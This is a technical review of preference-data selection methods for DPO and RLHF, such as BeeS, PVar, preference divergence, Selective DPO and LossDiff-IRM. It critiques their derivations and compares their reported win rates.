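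### Wrong labels and parameter shrinkage

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Less is More* that noisy labels make a model learn weaker preferences than the true ones, an effect they call parameter shrinkage. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that the labeler perceives the true reward gap $m$ between two responses plus an error $\zeta$. The better response then gets the "chosen" label with probability $\sigma(m+\zeta)$.

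These errors don't cancel out, because $\sigma$ flattens as the gap grows. Suppose the true gap $m$ is 2 and the error is equally likely to be +2 or −2. Without errors, the better response would win 88% of the time. With them, it wins 98% of the time when the error is +2 and 50% when it is −2, or 74% on average. Fitting a model to those labels would give a gap of 1.05 instead of 2. The errors also raise the share of wrong labels from 12% to 26%. At a true gap of 6, the same errors raise that share only from 0.2% to 0.9%.

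In this account, selecting pairs with large score gaps helps in two ways. These pairs have fewer flipped labels. Because the observed gap includes scoring error, their errors also tend to favor the chosen response, which inflates the learned preferences and offsets the shrinkage.

That offset is a weak reason to select data, because the two effects may not cancel. Shrinking every weight by the same factor wouldn't change which response ranks higher, and a developer using DPO could correct for the shrinkage by lowering $\beta$. Inflation is also a danger in itself. Deng and colleagues note that if a model can fit every label, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so training needs regularization or early stopping.

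The claim about flipped labels has better support. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) cites measurements in which preference models' accuracy roughly followed the logistic function of the gap, about 73% at a gap of 1 and 95% at a gap of 3. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 compare each of 512 pairs 12 times, using pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between an assistant's replies. GPT-4 agreed with the human label 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, and less than 50% of the time in the fifth with the smallest.

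### Preference difference

Lin and colleagues call the absolute reward gap of a pair its preference difference, and they offer another argument about label noise. An ideal loss, in their view, would count both possible labels, weighted by their probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. Ordinary training puts all the weight on the one label it has. For a pair with reward gap $\Delta$, the squared difference between the two losses is $(1-p)^2\Delta^2$. They average this over the dataset as

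$$\Big[\mathrm{Var}(p) + \big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^2\Big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^2\big]$$

The first factor is small when $p$ is high on average and varies little between pairs, so they recommend data whose gaps are large and consistent across pairs. This consistency is unrelated to the low spread among one prompt's responses that defines the high-average group.

The derivation is flawed because it splits the average into two factors, which requires $p$ and $\Delta$ to be unrelated, but Lin and colleagues define $p$ as $\sigma(\Delta)$. The error for one pair is therefore $\big(\Delta/(1+e^{\Delta})\big)^2$, which is zero for a tie, peaks at a gap of about 1.28 and approaches zero again for large gaps. This supports preferring large gaps to moderate ones, but not discarding ties.

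Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained reward models on the HH-RLHF pairs with the largest score gaps, then used those models for RLHF. GPT-4 compared the resulting models' replies with the dataset's chosen replies.

| Model and method | Full data | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B, RLHF | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, RLHF | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
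| Mistral-7B, RLHF | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% |

The large-gap subsets contained 40% to 60% of the data. Lin and colleagues chose the best proportion for each method after seeing the test results, which makes both the large-gap and random subsets look better relative to the full data. The large-gap subsets still beat the random ones by 6 to 11 points. Filtering left the reward models' accuracy on test pairs about the same but made them more confident, as one would expect if large gaps inflate the learned preferences.

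### BeeS, step by step

Deng and colleagues' selection method is called BeeS, short for Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection. It looks for pairs on which two different scorers agree with the label:

1. Train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with DPO on 2,000 randomly chosen pairs.
2. Calculate two gaps for every pair in the dataset. The external gap comes from a Skywork reward model and the implicit gap from the small model's implicit rewards.
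3. Convert each gap $m$ into a probability that the label is right. Gaps at or below a lower limit $L$ become 0, gaps at or above an upper limit $U$ become 1, and those in between become $(m-L)/(U-L)$.
4. Combine the two probabilities and keep the pairs with the highest result.

The combination formula is Bayes' rule for two independent sources, with both labels equally likely beforehand:

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

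If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the result is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08) = 0.86, which is higher than either input. If they are 0.8 and 0.1, the result is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18) = 0.31. A pair with two values of 0.6 gets 0.69, so it ranks well above a pair that one scorer rates high and the other rates very low.

These values aren't calibrated probabilities. Deng and colleagues set $L$ to −2 and let $U$ depend on the data. If $U$ were 6, gaps of 4.4, 2.8 and −1.2 would become 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. A gap of zero would become 0.25, although equal scores are no evidence against the label. Any gap below 2 would lower the combined score. BeeS therefore requires both scorers to rate the preferred response clearly higher, which is a stricter test than whether the label is probably right.

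### What large gaps did in training

In their first experiment, Deng and colleagues selected several sets of 2,000 pairs, each by a different method, and trained a Llama-3.2-3B model on each set. The TL;DR dataset contains summaries of Reddit posts. For UltraFeedback, the figures are win rates against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on the original AlpacaEval.

| Pairs kept | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
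|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50% | 84.25% | 82.86% |
| Large external gap | 66.25% | 82.25% | 91.18% |
| External gap near zero | 42.00% | 76.50% | 73.29% |
| Negative external gap | 22.00% | 69.75% | 25.84% |
| Large implicit gap | 30.75% | 92.25% | 89.81% |
| BeeS | 83.25% | 90.25% | 91.68% |
| Full dataset | 36.75% | 92.00% | 80.99% |

On UltraFeedback, training on 2,000 pairs with large external gaps beat training on the full dataset of about 61,000 by 10 points. Training on pairs with gaps near zero did almost 10 points worse than training on random pairs. But the random and near-zero sets both include pairs with negative gaps, which clearly do harm. Without a set of pairs with moderate positive gaps for comparison, the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the size of the gap and how much from removing disputed labels.

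Neither scorer was reliable alone. Selecting for large implicit gaps gave the best result on HH-RLHF but did much worse than random selection on TL;DR. BeeS was at or near the top on all three datasets.

The second experiment used 6,000 pairs, about a tenth of UltraFeedback, and two larger models. Llama-UltraFeedback takes its prompts from the same source, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses to each prompt, and a small reward model picked the best and worst. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

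| Training set | UltraFeedback, Base | UltraFeedback, Instruct | Llama-UltraFeedback, Base | Llama-UltraFeedback, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.61% | 22.92% | 9.61% | 22.92% |
| Random tenth | 12.33% | 22.74% | 11.58% | 31.51% |
| Large external gap | 16.61% | 26.28% | 21.11% | 35.10% |
| Large implicit gap | 19.33% | 29.71% | 18.88% | 33.71% |
| BeeS | 19.53% | 30.03% | 21.67% | 36.36% |
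| Full dataset | 17.32% | 28.64% | 19.92% | 32.31% |

Training on the tenth of the data BeeS selected beat training on a random tenth by 4.9 to 10.1 points and training on all of it by 1.4 to 4.1. Deng and colleagues ran each setting once and report no error bars, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but BeeS scored higher in every comparison. Combining the two scorers added at most 1.3 points over the better one. The main benefit of combining them is that a developer doesn't have to guess which will work better, since the implicit gap did better on UltraFeedback and the external gap did better on Llama-UltraFeedback.

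Gains on other models varied. Compared with training on the full data, BeeS raised the length-controlled rate from 18.0% to 26.0% for Mistral-7B and from 39.7% to 46.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B. For the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, the length-controlled rate rose only from 50.0% to 50.2%, although the raw rate rose by 2.9 points.

Deng and colleagues also tested BeeS in iterative DPO, where the model writes new responses before each round of training. Each round started with 20,000 prompts, and BeeS kept 5,000 pairs. After three rounds, the length-controlled rate for the Instruct model was 48.5% with BeeS and 44.5% with every pair. For the Base model, it was 32.3% with BeeS and 29.0% with every pair, although BeeS had been slightly behind after the first round. Selection shortened only the training step, and generating and scoring five responses to every prompt still took about 3.5 hours per round on four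 GPUs.

### Preference divergence: agreement across criteria

Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) look for agreement between criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. They define preference divergence, a different quantity from Lin and colleagues' preference difference, though both are abbreviated PD.

They start with a dataset in which each pair has a label for only one criterion. For each criterion, they train a small reward model on the pairs with that label, then use it to estimate gaps for the other pairs. After scaling each gap to lie between −1 and 1, they calculate

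$$\mathrm{PD}(z) = -\sum_{k' \neq k} \Delta \tilde r_{k'}(z)$$

where $z$ is a pair labeled on criterion $k$ and $\Delta \tilde r_{k'}$ is its scaled gap on another criterion. Suppose the label reflects honesty, and the chosen response leads by 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 on three other criteria. The divergence is −2.0. If the leads are 0.9, −0.5 and −0.8, it is +0.4, which means that the other criteria, taken together, oppose the label. The method keeps the pairs with the most negative values, so it favors large gaps in the same direction on every criterion.

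This method selected the subset whose raw win rate beat full-data training in the earlier comparison. Training Llama-3.1-8B on that subset, which held 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs, gave a length-controlled win rate of 26.1%. Training on all the pairs gave 21.1%, a random 30% gave 19.6%, and a filter based on one overall reward model gave 23.3%.

The full-data baseline is weak because each label reflects only one criterion, and nearly 30% of the pairs contain conflicts. Relabeling every pair by its average rating raised the full-data result to 22.2%. Zhang and colleagues' method still leads by 3.9 points in this fairer comparison, and it needs only one binary label per pair, while the relabeling needs ratings on every criterion. Selection and training take 18.6 GPU-hours with their method, compared with 10.1 for random selection and 33.6 for training on all the data.

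Keeping the most conflicting pairs made the model worse than it was before preference training. The same happened when Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a proprietary dataset for Taobao Live, a shopping service. Training on the half of that data their method selected gave a win score of 1.53 relative to the starting model, compared with 1.33 for all the data and 0.93 for the most conflicting half.

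### When a second scorer helps

The formula in BeeS assumes that its two scorers make independent errors. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between external and implicit gaps, which they take as a reason to use both. But two accurate scorers would correlate strongly, because both would track the same differences in quality. A weak correlation means at least one scorer is noisy or the two measure different things. Adding another scorer of the same kind would help less, because implicit gaps from 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models were strongly correlated, and combining them would count much of the same evidence twice.

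A second scorer also has to be accurate. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that keeps a pair when two reward models support its label. Human judgments agreed with 86% of the kept labels. With two older reward models, agreement was 71%, barely above the 69% that one of them achieved alone.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the same two kinds of gap in the opposite way. Their score, called alignment potential, subtracts the size of the implicit gap, $\Delta \hat r_\theta$, from the size of the external gap, $\Delta r$:

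$$M_{AP} = |\Delta r| - |\Delta \hat r_\theta|$$

BeeS rewards a large implicit gap and this score penalizes it, because the two methods use the gap differently. BeeS computes it with a small helper model, as a second check on the label. Huang and colleagues compute it with the model they are about to train, to measure what that model has already learned. They want pairs that the reward model separates clearly but the model to be trained does not.

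The absolute values protect against some reward model errors. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the language model's implicit reward was 5.5 points higher for the right one. Subtracting signed gaps would give 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, making the bad pair look extremely valuable. Subtracting absolute values gives 0.7, below the average of 1.3. In tests on the top 40% of two datasets, selecting by alignment potential gave better results than selecting by either gap alone. With ordinary DPO, though, implicit gaps start at zero, so before training the score equals the size of the external gap unless the developer uses an earlier model as the reference.

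### How PVar limits the gradient

The second argument for the rule is that prompts with similar responses produce little learning. Guo and colleagues prove an upper bound on the length of the DPO gradient for a prompt $x$:

$$\big\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x) \big\rVert \le C \cdot \mathrm{PVar}_\theta[x]^{1/3}, \qquad C = 8\beta \ell J$$

Here $\ell$ is the maximum response length and $J$ is an upper bound on how fast the model's logits can change with its parameters. PVar in this formula uses the implicit rewards of the model being trained.

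The proof draws two responses independently from the model and writes the gradient as $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[(1-p)D]$. The term $p$ is the predicted probability that the first response wins, and $D$ is the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Because both responses come from the same distribution, $D$ averages to zero, so only the departure of $p$ from one half matters. The rest takes three steps:

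1. Choose a threshold $c$. Pairs with $p$ within $c$ of one half contribute at most $4\beta\ell J c$.
2. By Chebyshev's inequality, the other pairs make up at most $\mathrm{PVar}/c^2$ of the total. They contribute at most $4\beta\ell J\,\mathrm{PVar}/c^2$.
3. The sum is smallest when $c = (2\,\mathrm{PVar})^{1/3}$, which gives a constant of about 7.56. Guo and colleagues round it up to 8.

A shorter argument gives a tighter bound. The length of $D$ is at most $4\ell J$, and the average distance of $p$ from one half is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{PVar}}$, so the gradient is at most $4\beta\ell J\sqrt{\mathrm{PVar}}$.

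More seriously, the proof leaves out the labels. If both responses are independent draws, each is equally likely to be the chosen one. At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, so PVar is zero and the theorem implies a zero gradient for every prompt. The actual gradient for a labeled pair is then $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}D$, which is generally not zero, since otherwise DPO could never begin to learn.

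Part of the idea still holds if a scorer's win probabilities determine how often each response gets the "chosen" label. In that case, the average gradient at the start of training is at most $4\beta\ell J$ times the square root of the scorer's own PVar. When the scorer gives responses similar scores, the labels are close to coin flips and their effects cancel over many pairs. But in their main experiments, Guo and colleagues always mark the highest-scoring response as chosen and use only one pair per prompt, so these effects cannot cancel.

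The paper also proves a bound that uses the PVar developers can measure in advance with a reward model. This bound adds an error term at least twice as large as the biggest disagreement between implicit and external rewards. At the start of training, a prompt with external rewards from −4 to 4 has an error term of at least 8, while PVar never exceeds 0.25, so the bound is too loose to distinguish one prompt from another.

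The case for PVar depends on training results, because even a tight upper bound on update size would show only that low-PVar prompts cannot cause large updates. High-PVar prompts might also cause small updates, and a large update can make a model worse.

### Training on high-PVar prompts

Guo and colleagues compared the half of each dataset with the highest PVar, the half with the lowest, and a random half. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

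| Model and prompts | Top half | Random half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The top half led the random half by 1.9 points on average. Guo and colleagues put the standard error of each result at 1 to 2 points, so most of the individual differences are inconclusive, but the consistent order makes a small benefit plausible. Preference training on the bottom half of UltraFeedback still raised the Llama model's initial score of 24.8% by 10.0 points, compared with 11.4 points for the top half.

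The training loss also fell faster on the top half, which Guo and colleagues take as support for their theory. A theorem in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) also links large, consistent gaps to faster convergence. But faster convergence is weak evidence that the pairs are useful. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the loss fell just as quickly on pairs with large negative gaps, even though training on those pairs made the model much worse.

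Choosing prompts by PVar also worked slightly better than choosing them by the largest reward gap. Guo and colleagues compared the two on HH-RLHF and WebGPT, using reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. PVar led in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 points in length-controlled win rate. Its lead was largest with the 3-billion-parameter reward model, so the results don't support their claim that PVar's advantage grows with the weakest reward model.

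In their last experiment, they trained on the tenth of UltraFeedback's prompts with the highest PVar, using the dataset's own labels from GPT-4.

| Training set | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 24.2% | 21.3% |
| Top tenth by PVar | 34.3% | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| Full dataset | 32.5% | 36.4% | 28.8% |

Training on the selected tenth worked at least as well as training on the full data, which could save a developer a great deal of labeling. But Guo and colleagues did not train on a random tenth, so we can't tell how much PVar contributed. Deng and colleagues' random tenth of UltraFeedback did clearly worse than the full data, which is some reason to think selection mattered here too. However, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a method that filters first by the model's uncertainty and then by reward gap, and found that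 random choice was a strong competitor at the same budget when the model wrote its own candidates.

### How far apart the responses should be

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) tested the effect of gap size more directly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 200 responses to each prompt, and the researchers built pairs from responses at set distances from the prompt's average reward. Training on pairs whose chosen response was two standard deviations above average and whose rejected response was one above gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.63%, compared with 48.18% for pairs with well-separated rewards. This counts against the idea that pairs of good responses with close scores are best, at least for on-policy responses.

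Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest gives the widest gap, but it did about 3 points worse than the best pair. With 200 responses, the extremes are likely to include scoring errors and broken text, and the model may learn little from them.

Melikidze and colleagues found that contrast also matters when choosing which two responses to label. Two methods that selected pairs with large predicted differences in quality did well. Two older methods successfully found the best responses, but the responses in the resulting pairs were too similar in quality, so models trained on them did worse than models trained on randomly selected pairs.

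Large gaps can also destabilize training when $\beta$ is small. Deng and colleagues trained Llama and Mistral models on 6,000 large-gap pairs with $\beta = 0.01$, and both sometimes produced repeated or garbled text. Their win rates fell by more than 10 points. For Mistral, the log-probability fell from −400 to −1,400 for chosen responses and from −600 to −4,600 for rejected ones. The DPO loss improved throughout because it depends on the difference between these log-probabilities, which grew from 200 to 3,200. Lowering the learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $3 \times 10^{-7}$, or stopping after one pass through the data, prevented the failure.

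## Easy or hard examples, and why the studies disagree

Researchers often defend a selection rule by arguing that a model learns more from easy examples, or more from hard ones. Experiments support both claims, partly because "hard" has three meanings in this literature:

- A prompt is hard if the responses to it have a low average score.
- A pair is hard if its two responses have similar scores.
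- A pair is hard if the model learns to rank it correctly only late in training, or never.

An example can be easy in one sense and hard in another. If a prompt's responses score 9, 9, 8 and 9, the average is high, but no two responses differ by more than 1 point. The Alignment Data Map's high-average group therefore combines easy prompts with hard pairs, so a finding that "easy data works better" could be evidence for or against using that group. A pair with scores of 9 and 3 has a wide gap, but the model will probably learn it late if the label wrongly favors the response that scored 3.

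### Prompts with low average scores

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, had a model answer each UltraFeedback prompt 10 times, scored the answers with a Skywork reward model, and ranked the prompts by average score. For training, they sampled five responses per prompt from the same model and paired the best with the worst. They compared training on the lowest-scoring quarter of prompts with training on random samples of the same size from the other prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last column is the average over three random samples.

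| Model | Before DPO | Lowest-average quarter | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.10% | 24.23% | 29.53% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.63% | 25.96% | 28.62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.75% | 34.31% | 34.76% |

Training on low-average prompts improved every model, but it helped Tulu and Mistral less than training on the other prompts did. The choice of prompts made almost no difference for Llama. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Llama's greater capacity, but Tulu-3-8B-SFT has the same number of parameters and comes from the same base model. A more likely reason is that Meta had already given Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct preference training, while Tulu had received only supervised fine-tuning.

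Xiao and colleagues tried three ways to make low-average prompts more useful to Tulu, which reached 34.37% when trained on every prompt. Ordering the prompts from high to low average gave 33.78%. Picking the chosen response from 20 samples instead of 5 gave 33.64% in one setting and 33.17% in another. Taking chosen responses from the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave 34.41% and 26.08%. They conclude that the model's ability limits what it can learn from these prompts, and that improving the chosen responses cannot fix this. The test with the larger model is inconclusive because one model wrote the chosen responses and another wrote the rejected ones, so Tulu could lower its loss just by learning to tell their styles apart.

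Dropping most of the low-average prompts worked better. With the 30% of prompts that had the highest averages, Tulu reached 38.89%, compared with 33.48% for a random 30%. Mistral reached 31.43%, compared with 29.24% for all the prompts and 27.88% for a random 30%. The selected prompts also gave both models their best results on Arena-Hard. The researchers compared proportions from 10% to 50% on AlpacaEval 2 and found 30% was best for Tulu, so Tulu's lead on that benchmark is probably slightly inflated.

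This is the best independent evidence for preferring prompts with high averages. It doesn't support requiring low spread, since each training pair contrasts the best and worst of five responses. It also adds to the doubt about Lee and colleagues' ablation, in which SimPO training on the third of prompts with the highest averages, regardless of spread, barely worked.

It is less certain that a low average means a prompt is difficult. When GPT-4o rated the difficulty of 800 prompts, its ratings matched their quarter in the ranking more than 85% of the time. But *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that harder prompts in open DPO datasets tended to have higher reward model scores for both chosen and rejected responses. The difference could arise because those datasets contain responses from many models, or because the study used its own scoring setup. A low average may also reflect how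 a reward model scores a whole topic.

### Pairs that the model learns late

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, define a pair's learned step as the point in DPO training after which the chosen response's implicit reward stays more than 0.4 above the rejected one's. They measured it for 300 test pairs in 40 runs, training four models on ten subsets each. The models learned the pairs in a similar order every time.

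Finding the learned step requires testing every pair after every update. A cheaper substitute is the DPO loss on pairs that a model did not train on, which ranks examples in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93. The resulting method, Selective DPO, has three steps:

1. Split the dataset randomly in half and train one model on each half with DPO. Repeat this twice with new splits, for six models in total.
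2. Calculate each pair's average loss under the three models that did not train on it.
3. Keep the pairs with the lowest losses, half of the dataset in the case of UltraFeedback, and train a new model on them from easiest to hardest.

These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback:

| Method | Mistral-7B-SFT | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 15.1% | 18.2% |
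| DPO, labels corrected with a reward model | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO, all pairs | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| Selective DPO | 27.1% | 24.9% |

The DPO figures in the first row come from Meng and colleagues, while Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for their own runs, so selection may not explain the whole gain. But the easy pairs still worked better for all four models in a separate test that used the same training recipe for each ordering. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard ones. The method also makes responses longer, and raw win rates rose more than length-controlled ones.

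The best cutoff seems to depend on model size. On a dataset of 7,000 pairs, the best share to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues estimated these values by fitting curves to scattered results, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Small implicit reward gaps

Qi and colleagues recommend almost exactly the opposite of Selective DPO. A pair's DPO loss, $-\log \sigma(\Delta \hat r)$, depends only on its implicit reward gap $\Delta \hat r$. The loss falls as the gap grows, from 2.13 at a gap of −2 to 0.69 at 0 and 0.13 at 2. With a single scoring model, keeping the pairs with the lowest loss therefore means keeping those with the largest implicit gaps. Selective DPO keeps the half with the largest gaps, while Qi and colleagues' method keeps the tenth with the smallest.

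Their scorer compares a preference-trained Llama-3 model with its earlier fine-tuned version. They used the selected pairs to train Tulu-3-8B-SFT with DPO. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for four datasets, one with human labels (SHP) and three with synthetic labels.

| Dataset | Smallest-gap tenth | Random tenth | Selective DPO, one tenth | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
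| SHP | 17.92% | 16.58% | 16.58% | 17.84% |
| Skywork | 20.56% | 19.60% | 17.46% | 18.13% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41% | 17.53% | 16.69% | 18.44% |
| RLHFlow | 19.85% | 18.57% | 18.09% | 18.74% |

The smallest-gap tenth beat a random tenth on every dataset, but by only 1.1 points on average. That is less than the standard error of a single win rate, and the four comparisons share the same test questions, so the advantage may be small or absent. Reward models trained on the selected tenth beat those trained on a random tenth on all four datasets, but trailed those trained on the full data on three. With the Skywork data, accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 83.5% with the full data to 61.4% with the selected tenth, slightly below the 63.4% for a random tenth.

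The comparison with Selective DPO is not decisive, because Gao and colleagues keep half of UltraFeedback and warn that keeping a much smaller share leaves only the simplest examples. Qi and colleagues also say that Selective DPO uses a policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which does not match the published procedure.

The smallest-gap rule may select pairs whose labels the scorer disagrees with, rather than close calls. It ranks pairs by signed gap, so those in which the scorer prefers the rejected response come first. If the scorer disagrees with at least a tenth of the labels, which is likely given how often other scorers do, it would disagree with the label on every selected pair. The theoretical argument for the rule doesn't apply to such pairs because it assumes that gaps are zero or positive.

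Deng and colleagues found that pairs with negative gaps from an outside reward model were very harmful, but the pairs Qi and colleagues selected were not. This may be because implicit rewards are so noisy that a negative gap is only weak evidence of a wrong label. This explanation is an inference, but it would also explain why the selected tenth performed so much like a random tenth.

Alignment potential, Huang and colleagues' score, also favors small implicit gaps but ignores their sign. They calculate the gaps with SimPO's implicit reward, which can be measured in the target model before preference training. A small gap then means that the model assigns both responses about the same probability. Alignment potential beat random selection by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 for their two models, and selecting by the external or implicit gap alone also beat random selection. The score's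 ranking depends on $\beta$, which scales the implicit gap. It approaches a ranking by large external gaps as $\beta$ approaches zero and by small implicit gaps as $\beta$ grows.

### The middle of the range

Instead of choosing one end, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, drop both. They began by estimating each pair's influence, meaning how much a training step on the pair would reduce the loss on a validation set:

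$$\mathrm{IF}(d) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_{\text{val}})^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; d)$$

Here $\ell(\theta; d)$ is the loss on pair $d$ and $\mathcal{L}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_{\text{val}})$ is the average loss on the validation set. The influence is high when both gradients point the same way.

One study divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. The low-influence third raised the loss on test pairs. The high-influence third lowered the loss at first but later raised it, a sign of overfitting. Only the middle third lowered the loss steadily.

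Calculating influence for those 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours on one H100 GPU, even for a 1-billion-parameter model. The practical method, LossDiff-IRM, replaces it with two quantities that took about five minutes:

- The implicit reward margin (IRM) is the pair's implicit reward gap after the model has trained briefly on the dataset.
- The loss difference (LossDiff) is the pair's loss under that model minus its loss under a model trained on the validation set. A large value means that training on the validation pairs also helps with this one.

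The method keeps pairs that fall in the middle range of both. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval against each model's own fine-tuned starting point, so the figures are much higher than win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model, trained with DPO | LossDiff-IRM, 64% | Random 64% | Reward model filter, 64% | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.08% | 75.93% | 83.76% | 78.41% |
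| Qwen3-8B-Base | 71.52% | 64.12% | 69.35% | 63.85% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 76.03% | 64.03% | 70.91% | 67.05% |

These leads of 7 to 12 points over random selection are large. Alignment potential came close on Qwen, with 71.11%, but reached only 80.88% on Llama. Training on only the pairs that LossDiff-IRM dropped gave 61.15% for Llama and 58.33% for Qwen, so those pairs still improved the models a little. The dropped set is smaller, which may explain part of its weak result.

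The method sets aside a fifth of the dataset for validation, and the researchers tuned its cutoffs as hyperparameters. Even after they flipped 40% of the validation labels, the method often beat full-data training. A validation set with so many wrong labels gives little guidance, which suggests that much of the gain comes simply from removing extreme pairs.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that a pair can help one model and harm another, so developers should score data with the model they plan to train. As evidence, they report that models from the same family select more similar sets than models from different families. Gao and colleagues, however, found that models from different families learn examples in a similar order. Both findings can hold if models mostly agree on which pairs are hardest but differ in how many of those pairs they can use. When Gao and colleagues used 3-billion-parameter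 models to rank data for a 7-billion-parameter model, the ranking still helped, though slightly less than the larger model's own ranking did.

### The quality of the chosen response

High averages and wide gaps have something in common. In any pair, the better response's score $s_w$ equals the pair's average plus half its gap:

$$s_w = \bar s + \frac{g}{2}$$

Raising either term while holding the other constant therefore selects pairs with a better chosen response. This could explain why two apparently opposite rules both work, since Pan and colleagues found that the chosen response's score mattered far more than the gap.

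Their experiments on a second dataset, Open Assistant 2, gave similar results. When the chosen response was always the best one, the length-controlled win rate varied only between 19.2% and 20.9%, depending on which response was rejected. When the rejected response was always the worst one, better chosen responses raised the win rate from 15.2% to 20.9%.

The DPO gradient shows how the rejected response can become almost irrelevant. Suppose the chosen responses are fixed and each rejected response is a fresh random sample from the model in training. The gradient of a model's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples, because its probabilities always add up to 1. At the start of training, when every pair has a weight of one half, this leaves

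$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

Apart from the constant, this is the gradient for ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues show that the two gradients remain close later in training if $\beta$ is small, except for a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In their UltraFeedback test, this form of DPO reached 37.6% and supervised fine-tuning reached 35.8%. The argument doesn't cover the common practice of using the worst of several samples as the rejected response, because that sample isn't chosen at random.

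If chosen responses matter this much, close pairs should still be useful as examples to imitate. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap and used DPO to train Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each. Wider gaps gave better results. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the gap from that of the chosen response's score, because on a 1-to-5 scale a gap of 3 is possible only if the chosen response scores at least 4.

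They then tried MixDPO, which uses DPO only for pairs with a gap of at least 0.5 and supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response for the other 7,387 pairs. This worked better than using DPO for every pair. They say this is because DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a close pair, as long as the rejected one's falls further. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this because it only raises the chosen response's probability.

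One result suggests that the quality of the chosen responses is not a complete explanation. When Xiao and colleagues picked the best of 20 responses instead of the best of 5 for prompts with low average scores, the chosen responses improved but the trained model did not. If scores are normally distributed, this change raises the expected chosen score by about 0.7 standard deviations, which may not be enough to make up for a low average.

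### The studies side by side

The table covers each study's main selection experiment. All of these experiments used UltraFeedback prompts except the one by Yu and colleagues, which used WildChat. "Model pool" means UltraFeedback's original responses from 17 models.

| Study | Wrote the responses | Labeled them | Scorer used for selection | Kept | Training | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
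| Lee and colleagues | Model pool | GPT-4 | Similarity to a GPT-4o answer | High average, low spread | SimPO, DPO | 33% |
| Yu and colleagues | Trained model | Reward model | Same reward model | Good, long rejected response and small gap | DPO | 23% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Trained model | Reward model | Same reward model | High average | DPO | 30% |
| Guo and colleagues | Trained model | Reward model | Same reward model | High PVar | DPO | 50% |
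| Deng and colleagues | Model pool | GPT-4 | Reward model and small DPO model | Large external and implicit gaps | DPO | 10% |
| Pang and colleagues | Model pool | GPT-4 | GPT-4's ratings | Large gap | DPO | 8% |
| Huang and colleagues | Trained model | Reward model | Reward model and trained model | Large external gap, small implicit gap | SimPO, DPO | 40% |
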